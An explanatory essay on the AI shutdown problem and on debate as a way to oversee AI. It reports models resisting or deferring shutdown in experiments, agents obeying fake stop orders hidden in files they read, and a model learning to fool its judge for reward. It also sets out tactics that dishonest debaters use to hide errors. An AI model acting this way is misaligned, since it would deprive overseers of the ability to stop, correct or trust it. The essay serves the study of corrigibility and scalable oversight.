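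## The off switch: proposals for an AI that accepts being shut down

If an AI is going to act, as Bengio's planned agent would, an obvious reassurance is that somebody can switch it off. This idea predates the field. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined keeping thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Turing and cites a 2015 press interview for a stronger claim, that an AI has no reason to resist the off switch unless somebody programs it to preserve itself.

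The bolder version is wrong, as the example of a coffee-fetching robot shows. Suppose the robot gets one point if the coffee arrives, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody switches it off on the way. If it can jam its switch without losing points, doing so raises its chance of success from 90 to 100 per cent. A robot that maximises points will therefore jam the switch, even though nobody gave it a fear of death. Stephen Omohundro made the general argument in 2008, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, summarised it by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The same arithmetic applies to a robot that sorts parcels or cures diseases.

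This gives an AI with a goal a reason to avoid shutdown, but it doesn't show that the AI will do so. A real system may have other goals that count against jamming the switch, such as doing what people tell it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar point against a well-known theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The theorem concerns what happens under most ways of rearranging an agent's values, which tells us little about how an agent with one particular set of values will behave.

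The shutdown problem is how to build an AI that works competently, shuts down when told to, and does not try to influence whether anyone tells it to stop.

### Making shutdown worth as much as carrying on

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed one of the earliest precise solutions in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the slightest hint of defection. A very capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if it valued an explosion exactly as much as success, it would leave all three alone, because disarming them would only complicate its plans.

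His method changes the AI's utility function, a rule that gives every possible future a score. The AI picks the action with the highest score on average. Armstrong tied the explosives to a random event, such as a quantum measurement, and adjusted the score of every future in which they go off:

new score = old score − average score if they go off + average score if they don't

Suppose surviving is worth 80 points on average to the AI and exploding is worth 5. Adding 75 points to every future with an explosion makes both averages 80, so the AI has no reason to care which happens. This method is attractive because nobody has to understand the AI's goals to use it.

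Armstrong pointed out several weaknesses himself. People could not sort all possible futures into the right groups, and letting the AI do it is risky. If the AI works out that the explosives are certain to go off, the correction involves dividing zero by zero. He also worried that an AI that rewrites itself might drop the adjustment. He wrote that it "feels evident" that such an AI would keep the adjustment unless it had some special reason not to, but that this was not automatically true.

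A few years later he joined Yudkowsky and two others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to examine the idea more closely. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, such as stopping it or changing its goals. They studied shutdown as the simplest case and set five requirements:

1. The AI shuts down if somebody presses the button.
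2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. It builds new systems, or new versions of itself, only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

A fixed reward for shutting down does not work. If the reward is smaller than what the AI expects from carrying on, the AI gains by stopping people from pressing the shutdown button. If it is larger, the AI gains by getting somebody to press the button, perhaps by doing something frightening. The amount needed to avoid both problems also changes whenever the AI's prospects change. Soares and colleagues thought penalties for deception or for blocking the button were no better, since an AI with a motive to deceive would search for methods that the definition of deception had missed.

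They therefore adapted Armstrong's correction. Write U_N for the score under the AI's normal goal and U_S for a score that rewards shutting down properly:

```
score = U_N        if nobody presses the button
score = U_S + f    if somebody presses it

f = (expected U_N without a press) - (expected U_S with a press)
```

The compensating term *f* depends on the action the AI is considering and always makes the two cases equally good in expectation. Soares and colleagues proved that this AI shuts down when somebody presses the button, and that it will not give up any of its normal score to make a press more or less likely.

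The second proof also reveals a flaw. Their example is an AI that runs a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. It can make the cranes obey the stop button, or save itself a little work by leaving that out. With invented numbers, the choice looks like this:

| | Cranes that obey the button | Cranes that ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal score without a press (U_N) | 100 | 101 |
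| Shutdown score with a press (U_S) | 1 | −1,000 |
| Compensation (*f*) | 99 | 1,101 |
| Total with a press | 100 | 101 |

The AI chooses the cranes that nobody can stop. This choice greatly lowers its shutdown score, but the compensation rises to offset the loss. However dangerous the cranes are, the AI won't spend any time making them stoppable, so the design fails the fourth requirement completely. The same is true of changes to its own code, which counts against what seemed evident in 2010.

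Another flaw is that the AI can have a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it gets 5 on average. But it could first build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the average score without a press is 10. The compensation raises the score with a press to 10 as well, so the AI builds the arm. Soares and colleagues compare this to managing the news. An AI that cannot reach its own button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive after any bad outcome, so that people press the button for it.

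They thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might solve the news problem, but that the crane problem was central to the balancing technique. A version by Armstrong avoided the crane problem, but it produced an AI that acts on false beliefs and takes bad gambles. They also had no definition of shutting down, so it was unclear whether the AI should drop the controls of a crane in mid-lift or stay on for days to dismantle what it has built. They concluded that the problem was "wide-open".

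In this case, an objection went through all four stages within one paper. The man who had proposed the idea helped write down what was wrong with it, and he and his colleagues answered the objection by admitting that they had no solution.

### Making the AI unsure what people want

Soares and colleagues also warned against trying to make an AI listen to people by making it uncertain about its goal. An AI that tries to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, but does not know what produces it, would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the right target.

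Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley thought that uncertainty could lead an AI to accept being shut down if it treated the human's decision as evidence. In their off-switch game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but does not know how good its plan is for her. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Switching off is worth 0.

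Suppose the plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and she always knows which:

acting at once = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

waiting = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot scores 4 points more if it leaves the switch alone. This improves on indifference, because the robot now has a reason to keep the switch working. If the human presses the switch, the plan was bad for her, and the robot's goal is to avoid such plans. A power cut caused by lightning would not indicate that the plan was bad, so the robot could sensibly guard against lightning and still accept her decision.

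People make mistakes, however. Let *e* be the probability that she gets it wrong, either by stopping a good plan or by allowing a bad one:

waiting = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

At *e* = 0.4, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once. If the robot is instead 95 per cent sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so an error rate of 5 per cent is enough to remove the advantage of waiting. With these payoffs, waiting is better only when the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot's own best guess. As the robot learns more about what she wants, it therefore has less reason to let her stop it, even if nothing has gone wrong with it.

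Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analysed a more realistic human, who errs mainly when little is at stake, and reached a similar conclusion. They accepted that deferring is sometimes a mistake. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not let the toddler switch it off. Designers also can't simply make the robot less confident than the evidence warrants, because in their calculations this made the robot less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

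They also noted that the game is limited because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

Later work found further conditions that affect whether a robot accepts being shut down. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), deferring is never the best choice for a robot that is certain about a fallible human's preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) showed that a robot with private information may avoid shutdown even when the human reasons perfectly. For example, the human may see only a 40 per cent chance that the robot's plan is good, and would rightly stop the plan if asked. If the robot has checked and knows that the plan is good, it loses 10 points by asking her.

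### An AI with a mistake in it

In these games the robot may be unsure, but its uncertainty is always of the right kind. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens when the programmers make a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which an AI learns a human's goals from what the human does.)

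The human in Carey's example has one of two sets of preferences, each with probability 0.5, and the AI doesn't know which. A risky plan is worth 2 under one set and −50 under the other, while a safe alternative is worth 1 under both. In 10 per cent of cases, the AI's code also has a sign error, a plus where there should be a minus, so it believes the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54.

Both numbers are higher than 1. The faulty AI is uncertain about the human, as it should be under the theory, but the risky plan looks better to it whatever it learns. When the human tells it to stop, it concludes that she has made a mistake. The disaster occurs in 5 per cent of all games and reduces the payoff by 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no game can have a payoff above 2, the average is negative whatever orders the human gives. Adding an off switch that the AI may choose to obey does not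 change the outcome.

Carey then tried the obvious repairs. If the programmers hard-code the AI to obey the switch, the human can order the safe plan first and then order a shutdown if the AI disobeys, which raises the average to 0.9. But the faulty AI will take a route on which the switch does not work if there is one. A large reward for shutting down makes even an AI without the fault shut down, so no work gets done. A simple form of Armstrong's indifference works if avoiding the switch leaves the AI slightly worse off. As in the crane problem, it fails if avoiding the switch brings a small gain, for instance because the AI can use the switch's hardware for something else.

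Another proposed fix, from earlier work by Smitha Milli and colleagues, has the AI obey for a trial period and tests whether it can predict the human's orders. If it can't, it defers to her permanently. Carey imagined an AI that gives a good action and a bad one the same label because it cannot tell them apart. It predicts every order perfectly, passes the test, and then takes the bad action forever.

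The numbers are arbitrary, so they do not show how likely such errors are. They also do not refute the theorem about the off-switch game, which assumes that the AI's beliefs are correct. But an off switch is meant for cases where something else has failed, and a guarantee that depends on everything else working is least useful in those cases. Carey recommended a small, separate shutdown module that engineers could verify by itself and that would work even if the rest of the system contained serious errors. The AI would also need some incentive to keep the module. Carey thought such a system was feasible but did not build one.

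Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already listed errors in the model as a subject for future work. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, cites Carey's paper for the point that an AI may resist correction if its uncertainty is badly specified. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, which Russell co-wrote, lists it among its references. Researchers responded with narrower claims. *Human Control* (2023), for instance, proves that a CIRL system handles shutdown properly if several conditions hold, including that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the AI knows what the human has observed.

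### Making the AI neutral about when it stops

The philosopher Elliott Thornley noticed that two of the theorems behind the shutdown problem, one of them his own, both assume that, given any two futures, the AI either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Any small gain breaks an exact tie. If an AI is indifferent between stopping today and stopping tomorrow, one extra point tomorrow gives it a reason to resist stopping today.

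Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes to drop that assumption, and explains how with ice cream. Somebody may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and still have none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, although they prefer the mint with chips to the plain mint. The chips improve one option without breaking the deadlock. Economists call such preferences incomplete. (Thornley first called his idea the Incomplete Preferences Proposal, and now considers that "a terrible name".)

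In Thornley's design, the AI has preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time. If it will be shut down at noon, it may prefer making ten paperclips before then to making five. But it has no preference between being shut down at noon and being shut down at midnight, however many paperclips it makes in each case. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an AI prefers an option if it always chooses it and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

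In the real world, an AI can rarely choose how long it runs, but it can change the odds. Suppose a short run is worth 4 points, a long run is worth 10, and the two are equally likely. The AI can give up 1 point to raise the chance of a long run to 90 per cent, perhaps by flattering its supervisor.

| | Short run | Long run | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 4 (50%) | 10 (50%) | 7.0 |
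| Pay to run longer | 3 (10%) | 9 (90%) | 8.4 |

An ordinary maximiser would give up one unit, because doing so raises its expected total from 7 to 8.4. Thornley's AI would not, because it compares the options separately for each lifespan, and giving up the unit leaves it with 3 instead of 4 in a short run and 9 instead of 10 in a long one. With some further conditions, he proves that such an AI behaves as if it were certain that it could not affect when it stops. This holds even if the AI cares only about paperclips, as the design intends. He offers it as a third line of defence, for cases where developers have failed both to give the AI good goals and to make it averse to resisting shutdown.

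A standard objection to incomplete preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but leave the trader worse off. For example, someone might swap mint with chips for pistachio, and then pistachio for plain mint. An AI that anticipated this might fill the gaps in its preferences and start caring about its lifespan. Thornley answers that it can instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but his proposal only needs this behavior to be possible and trainable.

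### What the experiments found

To train this behaviour, researchers have an agent play the same small game many times and reduce its reward when it repeats a lifespan:

reward = λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

*c* is the value of the coins the agent collects, and *m* is the most it could have collected in the lifespan it chose, so a longer run doesn't earn more just because it is longer. *i* is the number of the current game, *k* is the number of possible lifespans, and *a* is the number of times the agent has already chosen the same lifespan. With λ = 0.9 and two lifespans, an agent that ran long in the first game loses about 5 per cent of its reward if it runs long again and gains about 5 per cent if it stops early. Because it can't remember its earlier choices, its best strategy is to choose at random.

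Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first tried this on simple agents in a single grid of squares. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. The agents chose between lifespans fairly randomly, scoring about 0.75 on a measure where 1 is an even split. They also collected 11 to 18 per cent more of the coins available in their chosen lifespan than conventionally trained agents.

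A revised version of the paper, posted on LessWrong as *Towards shutdownable agents*, comes closer to testing the real question. It trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, only on choices between fixed lifespans, then tested them on 500 written problems like the one in the table above. Training cut Qwen's average probability of giving something up to influence shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23.

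That is a real effect on a kind of problem the models had not seen in training, but a model that still assigns a 30 per cent probability to interfering with its shutdown is not yet safe. Llama also overgeneralised, becoming reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so was better for every lifespan. The models only chose among labelled answers, so it is unknown how the training would affect an agent with real tools. The paper lists tests on such agents as future work.

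### What readers objected to

On LessWrong, a reader asked whether such an AI might build other agents that do resist shutdown, which the fourth of the 2015 requirements addresses. In reply, *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that the preference structure alone does not rule this out, but offers two reassurances. First, an agent can easily copy itself, and its copies would also be neutral, whereas producing a capable agent that is not neutral would take a separate training process. Second, since the agent will not give up anything to delay its shutdown, it will not give up anything to build helpers in secret, so people should notice if it builds them.

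The argument about copies is weaker than it looks because an agent in 2026 can call another company's model over the internet instead of training a helper, and that model may not have been trained to accept shutdown.

Another reader described an AI that wants to build a paperclip factory where a person is standing. The AI sends a drone to remove the person. It doesn't care about being shut down, and hides the drone only so that nobody shoots it down. Thornley replied that secrecy helps only if people would fight the drone but leave the AI running, and that in practice they would shut the AI down, which it would not resist. People would surely shut down an AI that sent a killer drone, but they often wouldn't do so over a smaller offence. For example, a programmer who dislikes an agent's change to the code will usually undo it and let the agent carry on, which gives an agent that wants to keep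 the change a reason to hide it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the training makes the agent less useful. In a grid where the agent can stop after two steps or press a button and continue for five, the trained agent chooses at random, even if the longer run would bring in far more coins. Thorstad compares this to reasoning that, whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you don't pay your taxes, which ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness ignores this kind of loss. Thornley's theory implies that the agent will not choose at random in more complex settings, where every action leaves some chance of every lifespan. But it will still give no weight to staying on, even when staying on would do a lot of good. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely an ordinary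 AI is to resist shutdown.

### What the formulas changed

Well before 2010, people in the field knew that an AI might resist being shut down. Writing proposals as formulas exposed failures that were much harder to find through discussion, such as an AI that provokes its own shutdown or one that will not spend a minute on a safe crane. Yudkowsky had complained that vague designs cannot be refuted, but Armstrong's was precise enough to refute with an example involving a coin and a small mechanical arm. Thornley found a way forward by going through the theorems' assumptions and asking which one he could drop.

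People still make the informal remark, though its more careful defenders now claim less. In 2015 the claim was that an AI would have no reason to resist. Thorstad, who takes the sceptical side in 2026, accepts that some current models resist in some situations. He describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned 13 models that their next step in a series of maths problems would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models kept working 88 to 95 per cent of the time. A plain instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent or less for two of them, but only to 72 per cent for the third, Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply.

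Thorstad doubts that an AI would resist an emphatic request to stop when carrying on meant catastrophe. A dog sometimes disobeys its owner, he writes, but "he will not eat me". He also thinks the theorems leave out the request itself, from which the AI would learn that something was wrong. That is a fair criticism of Thornley's theorem, but it leads back to the off-switch game, and so to Carey's sign error, because an AI can learn from a request only if its beliefs allow it to.

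An AI may not know who is asking it to shut down, a difficulty that the formal models mostly assumed away and that tests on current agents have since exposed. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded work sessions and gave seven models a tool for checking whether a request was genuine. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the type of work, with a high of 11.7 per cent for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set of tasks. Some confirmed that the request was genuine and still carried on. Kimi K3 behaved almost exactly like Russell's coffee robot when it put off one shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted".

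Without the checking tool, the failure rate on the same tasks rose to 47.5 per cent for Qwen, 29.1 per cent for Kimi and 23 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5, which had complied every time when it could check. A model that obeys every request will also obey fake ones. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop orders in files that the agents had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32, while Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none.

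## Debate between AI systems and the flaw its authors found

An off switch is useful only if someone can tell when to press it. If an AI designs a drug whose chemistry no human fully understands, its supervisors may not notice a mistake. They also can't train it to do better, because someone would have to judge which answers were good.

In May 2018, three researchers at OpenAI suggested using a second AI to help the human judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two systems to argue against each other in front of the judge, who knows less than either of them and decides which one wins. Irving, Christiano and their colleagues then tried to break the proposal, and in 2020 they published a flaw they did not know how to repair.

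### Why honesty is supposed to win

Both AIs see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the AIs improve by playing it repeatedly, much as AlphaZero learned chess. After training, people can ask for an answer without holding a debate.

Irving and colleagues give the example of somebody choosing a holiday. Alice, the first AI, recommends Alaska. Bob, the second, recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice answers that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to check this last point, rather than compare everything about the two places. Since each debater attacks the weakest part of the other's case, one line of argument can stand in for all the rest.

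The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A counting problem shows why that might be true. Suppose Alice says there are 169 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. Bob asks for her count in each half of the range. If the two counts add to 169, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that half and give a count for each part. After about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. A range of a million takes about twenty rounds.

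Irving and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to prove that a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, a huge class of problems that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. But Bob has to know which half contains the mistake, so the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues stated this assumption and called the mathematics an analogy.

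"AI Safety via Debate" also lists ten reasons to worry. For instance, judges may believe whatever they want to hear, or two honest AIs may forget how to spot lies, which would let one start lying again and win. The paper's only experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. A neural network shown six random pixels of a picture identified the digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time. This was encouraging, but both debaters could see the whole picture, so the experiment did not test what happens when neither can find the error.

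### People paid to lie about physics

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested the idea with human experts in place of the AIs. *Writeup*, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had posted by February 2020, describes the experiments. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, while the other argued for a worse one by any means available. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems. One was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

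The team first planned to show written debates to large numbers of online workers and compare their accuracy with a baseline. They dropped this plan partly because the workers rushed, and partly because even very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. Their new, much higher standard was that judges should find the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes. They wanted honesty to have an obvious advantage, so a small but significant improvement over a baseline would not have been enough.

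The debaters were mostly team members and paid contractors. For later rounds, the researchers screened outside judges with a short test. They accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the judges would be careful but still find the physics hard.

Whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win, the team changed the rules. One liar argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases", so water spills over the edge of the tub. The liar took "its" to mean only the ice when challenged on the first part, and the ice and air together when challenged on the second. In response, the team added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved before the challenge. The copy doesn't know which meaning will be convenient. People can't be copied, so a teammate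 who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

| What the dishonest debater did | How the team changed the rules |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and talked about something else | Each round is about one disputed claim, and the last round decides the winner |
| Made true statements that added up to a false impression | Debaters can also argue about which answer the statements support |
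| Switched between meanings | Cross-examination |
| Kept returning to the same question | Choosing the next topic costs points |
| Claimed 99.99 per cent certainty when 98 was right, and so won 98 times in 100 | Points for accurate probabilities instead of for winning |

One tactic still worked after all of this. Barnes had played both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She was confident that the distances had to be equal without friction, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that water would squirt farther from one pipe. When she played the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not identify the mistake.

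The team called this the long computation problem and published it as an open problem 21 months after the original proposal. In August 2020 they advertised for outsiders to help them look for flaws in the rules. On 23 December, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that the problem was general and gave it its current name, the obfuscated arguments problem.

### An argument with a fault that nobody can find

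Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument of 100 steps, and both debaters know from other evidence that its conclusion is false. Exactly one step is wrong, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater can say only that each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. If the honest debater picks a step at random for the judge to check, it will be sound 99 times out of 100, in which case the dishonest debater wins.

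The judge can't simply reject every long argument, because honest experts need them too. But trusting them is also risky. If each of 100 steps is 99 per cent likely to be right, and the steps are independent, the probability that all of them are right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An argument whose steps all look nearly certain is therefore more likely to be wrong than right. To be 90 per cent sure of the conclusion, the judge would need to be about 99.9 per cent sure of every step. In the physics debates, judges often needed at least 99 per cent confidence in a small final claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

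Producing such an argument takes no special knowledge. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks another claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. If A is false, the first part is wrong, and if A is true, the second part is. Someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which part to attack. The liar can then split each part in the same way, using new claims. Each round of splitting doubles the number of parts and leaves exactly one of them false, so ten rounds produce 1,024 parts, only one of which is false.

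Barnes and Christiano also gave an example from cryptography using RSA-2048, a very large number made by multiplying two primes. A computer can quickly show that it has factors, but finding them is far harder. A liar who claims that it has none can argue that there is no factor below some number X and none above it, and the honest debater can't say which half is false. Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would fool anybody in practice, since a judge could learn that searching for factors is hard. But as far as they could tell, they could build equally confusing arguments for every physics question they had studied, and those did not look suspicious.

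A reader on LessWrong suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the other side's argument was of this kind. The reply was that an expert often distrusts an argument because similar ones have turned out messy before, and that a judge can't check that feeling. Another question was whether the team had tested if other experts could find the flaws in the arguments. The team had not done so systematically. The evidence that these flaws are hard to find therefore came mainly from the people who had constructed the arguments, although long-undetected errors in published proofs make the claim plausible.

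Barnes and Christiano wrote that they had no fix. They had hoped two AIs could take a judge safely through an argument far too large for anyone to read. They now thought people could trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw, either because the argument was short enough or because it could survive a few errors. They believed many important decisions could not be justified by such arguments.

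The people involved already knew much of this. Barnes and Christiano credited Irving and others with raising the general problem several years earlier, and linked to a document as an example, but the document was private. The objection had therefore been in writing for some time where outsiders could not read it. The experiments added evidence that people could use the trick in ordinary language, and a public account of it.

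### Experiments on a different difficulty

The best-known experiments of 2023 and 2024 tested whether debate helps a judge who lacks information. Researchers at New York University hired half of the university's debating team. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that the debaters had a story the judge could not see and could show the judge verified quotations from it. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argued for an assigned answer that had a 50 per cent chance of being wrong. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues reported that judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy.

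Akbir Khan and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 with language models as debaters. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48 to 76 per cent and of human judges from 60 to 88 per cent. Without hidden information, most of the advantage disappeared. A 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone, according to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success at making judges more accurate by training the debaters.

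These results provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. A dispute about a story usually depends on a passage that someone can quote, so the honest debater knows where the lie is.

### Letting the second AI say "I don't know which"

Theorists had meanwhile found a safe way around the problem. In doubly-efficient debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, instead of expanding only the disputed parts. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024, explains that this full argument may be far too long for the AI to write, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

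A cheaper answer arrived in June 2025, four and a half years after the December post. Irving, by then at the UK AI Security Institute, devised it with Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version, in which the two AIs have different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives his own probability that the answer is yes.
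2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into smaller claims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another. He can say that exactly one is false without knowing which.
4. A computer draws a set of true and false answers from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the larger claim. Alice gains points if his earlier probability was off in the direction she predicted, and loses points if it was off in the other.
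5. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with more points at stake.
6. In the last round, a human judges a claim directly, and this verdict takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

Alice now has to find a faulty probability, whereas in the older game Bob had to find the faulty step. Suppose she offers a false conclusion supported by ten claims, one of which is wrong, and neither of them knows which. Bob says each claim is 90 per cent likely to be true, but one must be false, so the conclusion is false too. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, which makes Bob's 90 per cent only ten percentage points too low. If she hides the fault among ten more claims in the next round, he is off by about one point, and she can earn very little from errors that small.

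Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob, however powerful, if she can answer all the smaller questions and her argument is stable, in a sense explained below. They also prove that if Alice is dishonest, Bob always has a strategy that wins on average over many questions, whether or not her argument is stable. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the gap grows steeply with the number of smaller claims per round. The main multiplier is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can offer only a few at a time.

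### True claims that lose

An argument is stable if small errors in its parts have only a small effect on its conclusion. Let ε be the largest chance that any one of the smaller answers is wrong. The argument has stability ρ if, for every ε,

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that most studies do. For her claim to fail, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong. A 25 per cent chance of error in each favourable study could therefore be enough to change the conclusion, so *ρ* is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, an error in one of those 50 changes the conclusion, and *ρ* is 50. For a chain of 100 steps that all have to hold, *ρ* is 100.

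Bob can defeat a delicate argument by giving low probabilities to many of its parts, even if every part is true. Alice then loses even though her claim is true, unless she can find a sturdier argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, and think people should distrust any argument that needs a long series of imprecise judgements to be exactly right.

That is sensible for medical evidence, but claims about safety often have the fragile form. For example, a program is secure only if none of its parts has a vulnerability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that an AI which writes code should also supply many overlapping tests, so that the case for the code still holds if one test proves worthless. This will help with ordinary bugs, but it is less clear that it would work for a rare fault that every test misses for the same reason.

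The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three university researchers, found the error, repaired it and became co-authors. A footnote in the July 2026 version explains what happened.

The three then joined Brown-Cohen on a simpler method, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or pick one of her smaller claims at random, with the odds weighted towards those that matter most. If Alice lies about the drug studies, he has a one in four chance of picking a false claim. If she breaks down claims three times, his chance of picking a false one each time is one in 64, so he will almost certainly catch her within a few hundred repetitions of the debate. With 99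 studies at each level, checking everything would take 970,299 judgements.

The new method also gives stronger guarantees, because it works on every question rather than on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better if its only access to human judgement is through questions and answers. This is close to Barnes and Christiano's 2020 conclusion that people can trust an argument only if random checks would expose its flaws. The theorists have found ways to do those checks with much less work for robust arguments, but a judge still can't tell a long, fragile and honest argument from an obfuscated one.

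### The tests of 2026

Researchers have tested the prover-estimator game only on very small models. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter model on questions about long texts. The copies did not become more truthful, and they settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory and how such models learn, and deny that size alone explains it. But models that small often can't follow the game's rules, and theirs sometimes failed to state a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

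Simpler forms of debate have done better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its scores rose while its answers got worse. When a second copy of the model criticised its solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic, and then held up. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 per cent.

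But this worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. For that judge, refuting the truth was easier than defending it, the opposite of what the 2018 proposal needs. The limit fixed the problem, but a critic with 150 words can't always explain a subtle mistake.

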